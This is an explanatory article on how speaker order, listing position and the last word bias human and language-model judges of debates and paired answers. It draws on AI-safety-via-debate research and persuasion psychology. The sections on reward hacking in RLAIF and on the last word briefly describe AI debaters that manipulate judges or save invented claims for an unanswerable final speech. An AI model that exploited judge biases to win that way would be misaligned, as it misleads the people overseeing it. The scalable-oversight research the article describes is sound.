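# Speaker order and answer position: how they sway human and language-model judges

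## Judged comparisons and where order enters them

An order effect is a change in a verdict caused only by the order in which the same two sides appear or speak. Psychologists have long studied order effects in people who hear one case and then another. These effects now also matter in artificial intelligence, where people and language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which generate text) judge large numbers of paired texts. Developers use the verdicts to compare their systems and train new ones.

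### Debates and pairs of answers

AI debate is a method for supervising systems that know more than the people who check them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still weigh the point once Alice has raised it. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, agents that train by playing against copies of themselves should learn that honesty is the best way to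 win.

In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so researchers can measure how often the judge is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and language-model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without debate.

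In pairwise answer judging, the judge reads a question and two finished texts, with no exchange between the two sides, and picks the better one. People did this first and still do, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued for using language models, which can judge at a scale people cannot. Their main attraction is cost. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a language-model judge is orders of magnitude cheaper than a human one, and developers now use such judges to rank chatbot responses, score variants of a model, filter generated candidates and triage documents.

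The verdicts have several uses. In the experiments on short stories, they measure accuracy. Elsewhere, they rank models. A model's win rate (the share of its comparisons that it wins) feeds into a rating such as Elo, which is also used in chess. Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model to score well on the predictions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a debate to produce the score. One player writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the other attacks it, and a weaker language model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Any bias the judge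 has toward the first or last text it reads directly affects these rewards.

### Four meanings of order

"Order" can refer to four facts about a comparison. *Listing position* is whether an answer or speech appears first or second in what the judge reads. *Speaking order* is who speaks before whom, and therefore who can reply to what. The *last word* is a final speech that the other side cannot answer. The *label* is a side's name, such as "A" or "B", which suggests an order even when nothing else does.

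An invented dispute shows how speaker order and answer position differ. The question is whether a town's footbridge opened in 1931 or 1934. The correct answer is 1934. A plaque on the bridge is dated 1931, but that is when the builders laid the first stone; the council minutes describe an opening ceremony in May 1934. The judge has seen neither the plaque nor the minutes.

When the dispute is presented as a pair of finished answers, one line gives 1931 and cites the plaque, and another gives 1934 and cites the minutes. One has to come first on the page, so each has a listing position, and each will probably have a label too. Neither side replies to the other, so there is no speaking order and no last word.

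In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write their speeches for each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. The first round of the footbridge debate is therefore the same as the pair of answers. Before the second round, each debater reads the other's opening. The 1934 side then explains that the plaque gives the date of the first stone, while the 1931 side suggests that the ceremony in the minutes marked a reopening after repairs. If the debate stops there, neither debater can answer the other's second speech, so neither has the last word.

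Even when debaters write their speeches simultaneously, the judge reads them in a transcript, so someone has to choose which speech comes first. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), when two debaters wrote at the same time, the transcript always printed Alice's argument before Bob's. This choice affects only the layout, which can differ between readers of the same debate. Khan and colleagues showed each debater a version of the transcript with that debater's own arguments first.

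In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's speech from the same round before writing. Suppose the 1931 side opens with the plaque. The 1934 side can reply that the plaque gives the date of the first stone and that the minutes date the ceremony to May 1934. If there is only one round, the 1931 side can't respond that the ceremony may have marked a reopening. The 1934 side speaks second, appears second in the transcript and has the last word. If the organisers assign labels in order of appearance, it is also side B.

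| | Pair of finished answers | Simultaneous debate | Sequential debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing position | Differs between the sides | Differs between the sides | Differs, and normally follows speaking order |
| Speaking order | None, since nobody replies | None within a round | Differs between the sides |
| Last word | None | Neither side has it | One side has it |
| Label | Usually differs | Usually differs | Usually differs |

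Experimenters can separate these facts. In one format that Kenton and colleagues used for training in 2026, the solver answers the critic's attack before the judge votes, so the side that speaks first also speaks last. Michael and colleagues combined the two kinds of debate. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that debater A always spoke before debater B.

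In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the letter B belongs to the second option, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes two ways to tell them apart: shuffling the letters among the positions or removing the letters. Shuffling hardly changed how uneven the models' choices were. Removing the letters made the choices notably more even, so much of the apparent preference for position had been a preference for letters. The remaining imbalance varied irregularly across models and tasks.

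Liu, Liu and He (2024) made a similar separation for debates in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, using models that are now old. They varied the order in which the prompt listed the two sides as possible winners, the labels of the sides, and which side spoke last. Each of the three shifted GPT-3.5's verdicts, although one pair of labels, P and C, made no significant difference.

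Many designs do not separate the four. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story. Side A always spoke first and side B always gave the final rebuttal. Readers named the culprit correctly 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap could come from the listing position, the speaking order or both, and any advantage side B got from the last word would have narrowed it. There were also only four stories, and the true side spoke first in every version of two of them and second in every version of the other two. If the stories where it spoke second were harder, part of the gap has nothing to do with order.

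### What happens when the sides trade places

The natural check is to show the judge the same two sides in reverse order. This is simple with finished answers, because the line about the plaque and the line about the minutes can swap places without any change in wording. If the judge's choice changes after the swap, the cause is either the order or chance, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same text.

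Researchers can also swap the order of speeches within each round of a simultaneous debate, because neither speech depends on the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, turning debates on 100 disputed claims into 200 transcripts, with each debate shown in both orders.

Swapping the speeches doesn't work in a sequential debate, because the second speech responds to the first. If the 1934 side's speech appears above the 1931 side's, the judge reads a rebuttal about a plaque that nobody has mentioned yet. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* and for this reason swapped the arguments only in simultaneous debates, where judging twelve debates on a question in both orders gave them 24 judgments.

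Organisers of a sequential debate can repeat it with the other side opening. In the repeat, the 1934 side begins by citing the minutes. The 1931 side replies that the ceremony marked a reopening after repairs and that the plaque carries the true date. The 1934 side never makes its best point, that the plaque dates the first stone, because nobody had mentioned the plaque when its turn came. A judge who now chooses 1931 may be leaning toward the last speaker, or may just have read a weaker case for 1934. Changing who speaks first changes the evidence, so a difference between the two verdicts could come from that change, from bias in the judge, or from both.

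Irving and colleagues noticed the asymmetry in their own game and suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy, but warned that the resulting game might be noisier or harder for the agents to learn. Even with simultaneous speeches, studies can test "both orders" in different ways. Khan and colleagues kept each debate and changed only its presentation, while Kenton and colleagues in 2024 generated new debates for the reverse order, so the wording changed along with the positions.

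### Weighing order against correctness

How much order effects matter depends partly on their size relative to the correctness signal, which is how strongly one side being correct sways the judge's choice. An order effect that changes only the closest verdicts is a nuisance, but one stronger than the correctness signal makes the verdicts nearly useless. It also depends on what the usual precautions achieve. Developers can randomize, judging each pair once in a random order, or swap, judging each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts. Either method might remove the order effect or only spread it evenly over the two sides.

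To set two influences side by side, one needs a scale on which they add up. Percentages are a poor choice, and statisticians use log-odds instead. If a judge picks a side with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). The value is 0 when the judge is as likely to pick one side as the other, positive above 50% and negative below. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model language-model judges in this way. The log-odds that a judge prefers text *i* to text *j* are

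ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>* ± *b*,

where *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* are the scores that this judge implicitly gives the two texts and *b* is the judge's preference for whatever comes first. The sign is plus when text *i* comes first and minus when it comes second.

In the detective debates, the correctness signal *c* takes the place of the difference in scores. Accuracy was 63% with the true side first, which gives log-odds of ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53, equal to *c* + *b*. Accuracy was 41% with the true side second, which gives ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.36, equal to *c* − *b*. Half the sum of these values is the correctness signal, 0.08, and half their difference is the order effect, 0.45. On these figures, the order effect was about five times as large as the correctness signal, and without it readers would have found the culprit about 52% of the time, barely above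 chance. The estimate is rough because it treats the two pairs of stories as equally hard, and because one side was using deliberately manipulative rhetoric in most of the debates.

The same order effect can look very different in percentages. An effect of 0.45 in log-odds raises a side's chances from 50% to 61%, but from 95% only to 97%. A nearly certain judge will therefore seem almost unaffected by order, even if the effect in log-odds is just as large.

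The calculation also needs verdicts from both orders. The 63% alone gives log-odds of 0.53, which could come entirely from correctness, entirely from order, or from a strong correctness signal partly offset by a preference for the second speaker. *BayesJudge* (2026) states this formally for language-model judges. When a judge sees a pair in only one order, the log-odds combine its preference for the text and its preference for the position into a single sum, and more verdicts in that order cannot separate them.

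## Primacy and recency in people who hear two sides

Psychologists first concluded that speaking first was an advantage. Later experiments found the opposite, and some found no order effect. By the late 1950s researchers had mostly given up on a general rule and were asking which conditions favour the first speaker (primacy) and which favour the second (recency). The organiser of a debate controls some of the conditions they identified, such as how long the judge waits before deciding and whether anyone asks for an opinion halfway through.

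### From a law to a list of conditions

Lund (1925), in *The Psychology of Belief*, proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion", which holds that the side people meet first persuades them more. He wrote paragraphs arguing for and against three general propositions, one of them about whether all men should have equal political rights. Murphy and Murphy report in *Experimental Social Psychology* that six groups of twenty students read both sides, three starting with the arguments in favour and three with the arguments against. The students rated each proposition on a scale from −10 to +10 before reading, after the first side and after the second. One group's average rating for the first proposition rose from +0.5 to +6.8 after the arguments in favour, then fell to +3.3 after the arguments against.

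The first side moved this group by 6.3 points, and the second moved it back by 3.5. Welden (1961) reports in *The Effect on Attitudes and Retention of Message Order in Controversial Material* that the groups with the reverse order showed the same pattern, with opinion moving toward whichever side came first and not all the way back. Without those groups, the result could just mean that Lund had written better arguments in favour. Welden also points out that Lund never calculated whether his differences were larger than chance would produce.

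Cromwell found the reverse in 1950, in *The Relative Effect on Audience Attitude of the First Versus the Second*. His listeners heard recorded speeches, rated equally effective beforehand, for and against a proposition. The second speech had more influence whichever side it argued, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

Lund's and Cromwell's experiments differed in more than whether the students read or listened. Welden suspected that the effect of order depended on which side the audience already favoured, which neither Lund nor Cromwell had analysed. He gave 225 students a message with equal material for and against college fraternities and sororities, and expected them to end up with more extreme attitudes if the side they agreed with came first. Order made a significant difference to students who began in favour of fraternities, but not to those who began against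 them. The second group was a poor test, though, because its members did not stay opposed.

Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined this contradiction in a 1957 volume, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Cohen (1964) summarises its experiments in *The Communication*. In one of them, Hovland and Mandell gave half the participants the arguments in favour first and the other half the arguments against first, with a questionnaire after each side, much as Lund had done. Some groups showed primacy, but most showed recency. Hovland and Mandell speculated that Lund's students had been more eager to learn the first text and had committed themselves to the first opinion they wrote down.

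Another experiment in the volume tested that second idea. People heard one side of a controversial issue without knowing that the other side was coming. Half of them then wrote down their opinions for publication, and half wrote them anonymously. When the other side followed, it changed fewer minds among those who had written for publication, which is a primacy effect. Writing anonymously had no such effect. The experimenters attributed the difference to people wanting others to see them as consistent once they have taken a public position.

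Luchins wrote two blocks of information about a stranger, one describing an introvert and the other an extrovert. Readers who got both based their impression mainly on the block that came first. To weaken this effect, he warned some readers before they started that first impressions can be wrong, gave others the same warning between the blocks, and had a third group do arithmetic between the blocks. In all three groups the second block had more influence than the first, most of all among readers warned at the start. Telling judges to "beware of first impressions" may likewise replace a bias toward the first side with a bias toward the second, so anyone who does this should measure the result in both orders.

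### What a week's delay does

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell published the best-known experiment on timing in 1959. They used the transcript of a real lawsuit in which the plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. Material for the two sides is usually mixed together during a trial. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how Miller and Campbell edited the transcript so that everything supporting the plaintiff was in one block and everything supporting the defendant was in another. They could then vary the delay between the two blocks and the delay between the second block and the verdict.

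They predicted that persuasion would work like memory. As Smith explains in *Primacy/Recency Effects*, a first message interferes with the processing of a second that follows immediately, which gives the first an advantage. But the first message also fades, so a second message that arrives much later will be stronger in memory. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so an hour's difference in age is noticeable when one message is an hour old and the other is fresh, but hardly matters when both are a week old.

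To illustrate the prediction with invented numbers, suppose a listener's memory of a case has a strength of 100 right after the case ends, 85 after an hour and 30 after a week, and that being heard first adds 15 points that don't fade. The table compares these strengths with what Miller and Campbell found.

| Timing | First case | Second case | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases together, verdict at once | 85 + 15 = 100 | 100 | Neither primacy nor recency |
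| Both cases together, verdict a week later | 30 + 15 = 45 | 30 | Primacy |
| A week between the cases, verdict at once | 30 + 15 = 45 | 100 | Recency |

The results fit the hypothesis, and LibreTexts adds that after a week between the cases people remembered much more about the side they had heard last. Chester Insko in 1964, and Warner Wilson and Howard Miller in 1968, varied the timing of arguments and verdicts again. Smith writes that some data from this line of work supported the hypothesis, but that the findings were "not straightforward" and how much people remembered did not strongly predict how far a message persuaded them. That last finding is a serious problem for an explanation based entirely on memory. The delays may change verdicts for some other reason, for example because a listener who has a week to think about one case makes up their mind about it.

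Most judges of debates and paired answers are in the first row of the table, since they take in both sides in one sitting and decide straight away. Order can still affect them. On the memory account, the result is even only because the advantage of coming first and the freshness of what came last happen to be about equal. A longer debate or a duller first speech could make either effect the stronger one.

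### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) offers an explanation of order effects that doesn't depend on forgetting. In the model, a person adjusts their current belief after each piece of evidence, and the adjusted belief becomes the starting point, or anchor, for the next piece. Order matters because of a contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the larger the current belief is, the more it is lowered by negative information and the less it is raised by positive information.

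For evidence that counts plainly for or against a claim, the model has one rule for each kind. Let *S* be the strength of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let *s* be the strength of the new item, also from 0 to 1. After a favourable item,

*S<sub>new</sub>* = *S<sub>old</sub>* + *β*(1 − *S<sub>old</sub>*)*s*,

and after an unfavourable one,

*S<sub>new</sub>* = *S<sub>old</sub>* − *α S<sub>old</sub> s*.

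The constants *α* and *β* are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence, respectively, where 1 means full sensitivity. Favourable evidence moves belief part of the way to 1, and unfavourable evidence moves it part of the way to 0, so an item has more effect when belief has further to move in its direction.

Suppose a person with full sensitivity starts with a belief of 0.5 and meets one favourable and one unfavourable item, each of strength 0.6. If the favourable item comes first, belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.8, and the unfavourable item then removes 60% of that, leaving 0.32. In the other order, belief first falls to 0.2, and the favourable item then adds 60% of the remaining 0.8, bringing it to 0.68. The same evidence leaves the person doubtful in one order and fairly convinced in the other, because the last item has more influence. If judges chose the claim with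 those probabilities, the order effect would be 0.75 in log-odds, compared with 0.45 in the detective debates.

The gap between the two final beliefs has a simple form. With full sensitivity, a favourable item of strength *p* and an unfavourable item of strength *q*, the final belief is

(*S* + *p*(1 − *S*))(1 − *q*) when the favourable item comes first, and

*S*(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *S*(1 − *q*)) when it comes last.

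Subtracting the first from the second leaves *pq*, which in the example is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The gap does not depend on where the person started. It grows with the strength of the evidence on both sides, so this kind of recency does the most damage in a close contest between two strong cases. It also shrinks quickly as people become less responsive. If both sensitivities are one half, the gap falls to a quarter of its size, 0.09.

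In the model, even the weaker case can win if it comes last. In the footbridge dispute, suppose the council minutes count for 1934 with a strength of 0.8 and the plaque counts against it with a strength of 0.5. A judge whose belief in 1934 starts at 0.5 and who reads about the minutes first goes up to 0.9, then down to 0.45, and ends up leaning slightly toward the wrong year. A judge who reads about the plaque first goes down to 0.25, then up to 0.85. An ideal reasoner who added up the log-odds of independent pieces of evidence would reach the same total in either order.

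Under the model, order also has no effect when all the evidence points the same way. Two favourable items each remove a share of the remaining doubt, and the result is the same whichever comes first. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) highlights this prediction for auditors, who update their view of a company's accounts with each piece of evidence they collect. The model predicts recency only for mixed evidence, which is what two opposing debaters supply.

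Experiments support the prediction for step-by-step judgments. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found significant recency when the evidence conflicted, and a larger effect when the conflicting items differed more in value. The recency remained significant even after training meant to help people understand the task.

Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from order effects either. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues tested the model on experts because it predicts that the same disconfirming item has more impact the stronger the existing belief. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts gave tax professionals ambiguous cases and varied the order of the information and what the client wanted. Order affected only the experienced professionals, and the client's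 wishes affected only the inexperienced ones. An organiser therefore can't assume that expert judges who ignore other irrelevant things will also ignore order.

Lund's results don't fit the model well. His students gave a rating after each side, which should have produced recency. The group that started at +0.5 had 9.5 points of the scale above it and moved up 6.3 after the first text. It then had 16.8 points below it but moved down only 3.5 after the second. The groups that read the texts in the reverse order showed the same pattern, so better arguments on one side can't explain it. Commitment to the first rating might explain it, if that commitment was strong enough to outweigh the contrast effect.

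The model predicts primacy when people wait until the end to judge everything together. The first item is then the anchor, and people combine the remaining items into a single adjustment, so the later items carry less weight. *Number averaging behavior* reports a similar rule from research on how people combine a series of words or numbers. Hendrick and Costantini had concluded that primacy generally appears only when people give one final response, and that other ways of responding produce recency or no order effect. Hogarth and Einhorn made an exception for complicated material. People who can't keep all of it in mind tend to update as they go, even when asked only for a final opinion, and the model then again predicts recency. This could easily happen to a judge reading a long technical debate.

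### Asking for an opinion halfway

If the number of judgments matters this much, adding or removing a question in the middle should change the order effect. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports three relevant experiments with 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. They read two short texts. One described individual studies in favour of homeopathy, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, everyone who read the texts rated the trustworthiness of homeopathy research after each one.

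In each of three experiments, the text that people read last had more influence on whether they gave up their belief. In the first, those who read the favourable studies before the scientific consensus were 16 percentage points more likely to end by saying that homeopathy does not work than those who read the same texts in reverse order. The difference was 15 points in the second experiment and 18 in the third, a preregistered replication for which the researchers had published their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance.

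The order effect disappeared in the third experiment among groups who gave no rating between the texts. In these groups, reading the favourable studies first made people 3 points less likely to reject homeopathy, a difference well within chance. The midway rating changed the effect of order on the log-odds of ending in disbelief rather than still believing by 1.14, which was statistically significant. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the researchers had assigned people to the conditions at random.

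The researchers explain the result by a wish to be consistent. In the first experiment, people who had just read the favourable studies rated the research 5.35 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 4.81 for people who had just read the consensus. The researchers' explanation is that people who had called the research trustworthy found it harder to dismiss when the next text told them what it showed overall. People who changed their minds about homeopathy tended to keep their trust ratings steady, while those who kept their belief tended to lower them. The belief-adjustment model offers another explanation, because a question between the texts also encourages people to update step by step. The experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, since the same question could both make people want to stay consistent and encourage step-by-step updating. However, order had no detectable effect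 when the question was left out, which counts somewhat against the model because it predicts primacy in that case.

This seems to contradict the 1957 experiment on public commitment, in which an opinion given halfway produced primacy. The difference may lie in what people committed themselves to. In 1957 they had published a conclusion about the issue, so agreeing with the second side meant taking it back. The believers in homeopathy had endorsed a source of evidence, which the second text then used against their belief. A midway question can therefore push the final verdict in either direction, depending on its wording. In a debate, asking "who is winning?" might have the opposite effect from asking "how reliable are the documents both sides cite?"

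The homeopathy texts were unbalanced, however, because one summarised all the evidence and the other a handful of studies. Every participant also began on the same side, so the 15 to 18 points measure how order affected people who were giving up a belief. A judge with no prior opinion about a footbridge may react to order less, or differently.

### Attention, familiarity and accountability

How carefully people think about the messages also affects whether the first or the last one sways them more. Smith summarises research by Duane Wegener and colleagues, including a 1994 paper with Curtis Haugtvedt, which found primacy in people who were motivated and able to process the messages and recency in people who were not. A likely reason is that careful readers form a solid opinion from the first message and then use it to argue against the second. Less careful readers form no firm opinion, so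 the last message they read is the easiest to rely on. In a related experiment from 1992, Haugtvedt and Richard Petty persuaded people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't to the same degree, then gave both groups a weak opposing message. The first group held on to their opinion, while the second moved toward the new message.

Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990), in *Juror interpretations of ambiguous evidence*, found the same division in a mock trial. One side presented an ambiguous confession and explained why it fitted their version of the crime, and then the other side explained why it fitted theirs. Mock jurors who enjoyed thinking more tended to accept the first interpretation, and those who enjoyed it less tended to accept the second. If a jury contains both kinds of people, their order effects can cancel in the average, so an experiment that reports no overall order effect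 may still contain many individual verdicts that order decided.

That makes it risky to assume that more attentive judges will be fairer. The direction of the order effect also depends on how the material is divided. In 2001 Petty and three colleagues gave students arguments for and against an exam policy, either grouped into separate chunks or run together. With separate chunks, the keen thinkers showed primacy and the others recency, as in the earlier studies. When the arguments ran together, both effects reversed. Most laboratory studies of persuasion present one complete case and then the other, as Miller and Campbell did when they rearranged their trial. A debate with several rounds alternates between the sides, so it may more closely resemble the unchunked version, and the usual prediction for careful readers could be wrong.

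Familiarity with the topic also affects which side has the advantage. In 1961 Robert Lana gave one group a long introductory talk on an unfamiliar subject, a second group a short talk and a third group none. Twelve days later all three groups received arguments for and against. People who had heard the long talk were more likely to favour the side that came first, while those who had heard no talk favoured the side that came last. In 1963 he found that college students showed primacy on a controversial topic but no order effect on an uncontroversial one. High-school students showed no order effect on either.

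Smith reports that Philip Tetlock and colleagues found less primacy and less recency when people were personally responsible for a decision or believed that its outcome was important. This seems to conflict with the finding that motivated people show primacy, but the two findings may involve different kinds of motivation. Someone who is interested in an argument may make up their mind early, whereas someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to wait for the rest of the evidence. If so, an organiser who wants to reduce order effects would do better to ask judges to justify their verdicts than to recruit enthusiastic judges. However, Tetlock's evidence came from impressions of people and might not apply to judgments about competing arguments.

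*Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency* (Rosnow, Holz and Levin, 1966) proposed a system that assumes some variables are better than others at inducing primacy or recency. In a real debate, several of these variables are present at once and may compete. A judge might be attentive, which favours primacy, but give a running score, which usually favours recency, on a subject they know nothing about, which also favours recency. This research gives no reliable way to add up those effects and predict the verdict.

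### A judge who can reread the transcript

Someone judging a written debate can usually go back to the beginning, but someone listening to one of Cromwell's recordings could not. How far the older findings apply to people who read a debate depends on which mechanism caused those findings.

Rereading works best against order effects caused by forgetting or flagging attention. The recency that Miller and Campbell found after a week's delay depended on people's memory of the first case having faded, and a judge with the transcript can reread that case in minutes. The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed flagging attention as a cause of primacy. If readers skim the second side because they are tired, they can make up for it by reading that side again.

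Step-by-step adjustment is harder to undo. Suppose the judge in the worked example reads the favourable item and then the unfavourable one, reaches 0.32, and rereads both in the same order, giving them full weight each time. Belief rises to 0.73 and then falls to 0.29. With the unfavourable item first, belief goes from 0.68 down to 0.27 and then up to 0.71. The second reading widens the gap between the two orders from 0.36 to 0.42. If the judge at 0.32 instead rereads the items in the opposite order, belief ends at 0.65, because the favourable item now comes last. This treats a repeated argument as new evidence, which a sensible reader would try not to do. But it does show that having the transcript doesn't by itself protect a judge from order effects, since the item they read last may matter more than the one that comes last on the page.

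A judge who has settled on a side may also stay committed to it after rereading the transcript, because they can look for support and pay less attention to the rest. The mock jurors who enjoyed thinking were the ones who kept to the first interpretation of the confession, so extra effort won't necessarily undo a first impression.

Order effects have also occurred when people read the arguments, as Lund's students and the believers in homeopathy did. The believers had to pass a short comprehension check on each text. Their order effect depended on whether they were asked the midway question, although the texts were the same. People who understood both texts could still reach different verdicts depending on the order, so order effects do not require poor comprehension.

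A direct test would give judges the same simultaneous debate in both orders and randomly assign them to read it once or move through it freely before giving a single verdict. Free rereading should shrink the order effect if forgetting or inattention causes it, but not if early commitment does. In that case, a record of which passages judges return to should also show them favouring the side they preferred after the first reading. The experimenters could not ask judges midway who is ahead, because the question itself could produce the effect they were trying to measure.

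## The advantage of the last word

A judge may favour the final speech of a debate because it is the most recent. The speech may also make the other side's case look worse because it contains a reply that nobody has answered. Rereading the debate can reduce the effect of recency, but it can't show the judge how the other side would have answered.

In a simultaneous debate, neither side has the last word, but the last speech in the transcript may still benefit from recency. In a sequential debate, the side that speaks last normally has both advantages, and most experiments can't separate their effects.

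The second speaker in a sequential debate also gets one more reply than the first. Over three rounds, the second speaker answers three speeches and the first answers two, whereas in a simultaneous debate of the same length each answers two. Adding rounds to a sequential debate brings the number of replies proportionally closer, from one and none in a single round to ten and nine in ten rounds, but the first speaker still can't answer the last speech.

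### Is the last word unfair?

In their 2025 comparison of the two formats, Carro and colleagues describe the second debater's advantage as unjustified. That debater gets an extra chance to attack, and the first debater can't refute the final speech, which may bias the judge. The argument depends on three premises: the last speaker can attack without being answered, the judge doesn't allow for this, and the wrong side gains as much from it as the right side. If all three hold, speaking last improves a side's chances for a reason unrelated to the truth.

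In any sequential debate, the last speaker's attack goes unanswered, but this matters only if the other side had something left to say. In the one-round footbridge debate, the 1931 side never gets to suggest that the ceremony in the minutes marked a reopening, but it could have made that point in advance if it had expected its opponent to cite the minutes. In a longer debate, both sides may run out of new points before the end. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that cutting their debates from three rounds to one did not significantly change how often judges were right, which suggests that later replies added little on their questions.

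It is less certain whether the judge allows for this advantage. A careful judge knows that the first speaker is silent at the end only because the debate is over, and can ask what that speaker would have said. This works if the judge can think of the answer. But judges in AI debate usually know less than the debaters, and someone who has seen neither the plaque nor the minutes is unlikely to guess that there was a reopening. The judge could instead trust every last speech a little less. That would protect the first speaker from a bluff, but it would also weaken a last speech that was right.

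The third premise is the most doubtful. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, as the original proposal for AI debate claims, a final reply should help the correct side more. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.85) when neither side has the last word. The table compares a last word that helps both sides equally with one that helps the correct side four times as much. The values are invented.

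| Value of the last word, in log-odds | Accuracy when the correct side speaks last | Accuracy when the wrong side speaks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to either side | 78% | 61% | 69% |
| 0.8 to the correct side, 0.2 to the wrong side | 84% | 66% | 75% |

In the second case the format is unfair to whoever speaks first, but the judge makes fewer mistakes than when neither side has the last word. The organizer of a debating contest would object to this format, but someone who only wants correct verdicts might accept it.

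However, even if lies are easy to expose, a debater needs a chance to reply to them. Nobody can answer the last speech, so it is the safest place for the wrong side to invent something. Debaters trained to win would have a reason to save their boldest claims for it. Theory alone can't settle which tendency is stronger, so researchers would have to report accuracy separately for debates in which the correct side spoke last and those in which it spoke first.

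### Judges who favour the closing side

The largest body of evidence on human judges comes from debate.org, a website where members debated in writing and other members voted on who had argued more convincingly. In their 2024 study of model judges, Liu and colleagues report that always picking the side that spoke last agrees with the voters 67.5% of the time.

The rule that the last speaker wins does not succeed merely because the opposing side, Con, has an advantage. Con spoke last in about 78% of debates but won only 55% to 63%, depending on the number of rounds, which is too little to explain the rule's 67.5% success rate. If Con won 63 of 100 debates, the highest figure, and spoke last in 78, the rule could reach 67.5% only if Con won about 54 of the 78 debates it concluded and 9 of the other 22. Con would then win about 70% of the time when it spoke last and 40% when it didn't. This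 assumes that the 67.5%, which comes from a larger set of debates, also applies to these.

The speaking order was not random, though. One member posted a challenge and another accepted it, so the member who spoke second could look for weak opening arguments or inexperienced opponents. That choice probably explains some of the gap.

To test language models, Liu and colleagues selected 1,300 debates in which the side voters chose had spoken last exactly half the time. A judge who agreed with every vote would therefore pick the last speaker in 50% of debates. GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 63% to 67%, depending on how the prompt labelled the sides, and GPT-4 did so in 53% to 55%. GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker in a small second collection of 52 moderated debates. The stronger model showed much less bias in the main test, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

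A judge who always agreed with the voters might still favour the last speaker, because the voters may have done so themselves. In the site's ordinary mix of debates, sharing that preference would make a model seem more accurate. GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 86% of those debates, and some of that agreement could come from a shared bias.

Competitive debating offers a comparison with more experienced judges. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collected transcripts of 22 knockout debates from major university championships. These debates follow the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams support the motion and two oppose it, but each team competes against the other three. The two opening teams alternate for four speeches, then the two closing teams alternate for four more, and Closing Opposition speaks last. In most debates, the judges sent two teams to the next round.

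| Team | Speeches | Wins awarded by the human judges | Times GPT-4 picked the team, in 66 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | 1st and 3rd | 8 | 0 |
| Opening Opposition | 2nd and 4th | 16 | 0 |
| Closing Government | 5th and 7th | 8 | 10 |
| Closing Opposition | 6th and 8th | 6 | 56 |

GPT-4 judged each debate three times and picked the team with the last word in 56 of 66 verdicts. The human judges gave that team the fewest wins. Twenty-two debates are too few to show that speaking last is a disadvantage, but the human verdicts give no sign that experienced judges reward it.

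Liang and colleagues suggest that when the teams are about equally strong, the model prefers the one that can refute the others without being refuted. That explains the 56 verdicts for the team that spoke last, but not the other ten. If only the last word mattered, those ten should have been spread over the other three teams, but all ten went to the team that spoke second to last. GPT-4 seems to have favoured whatever came late in the transcript, which averaged about 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

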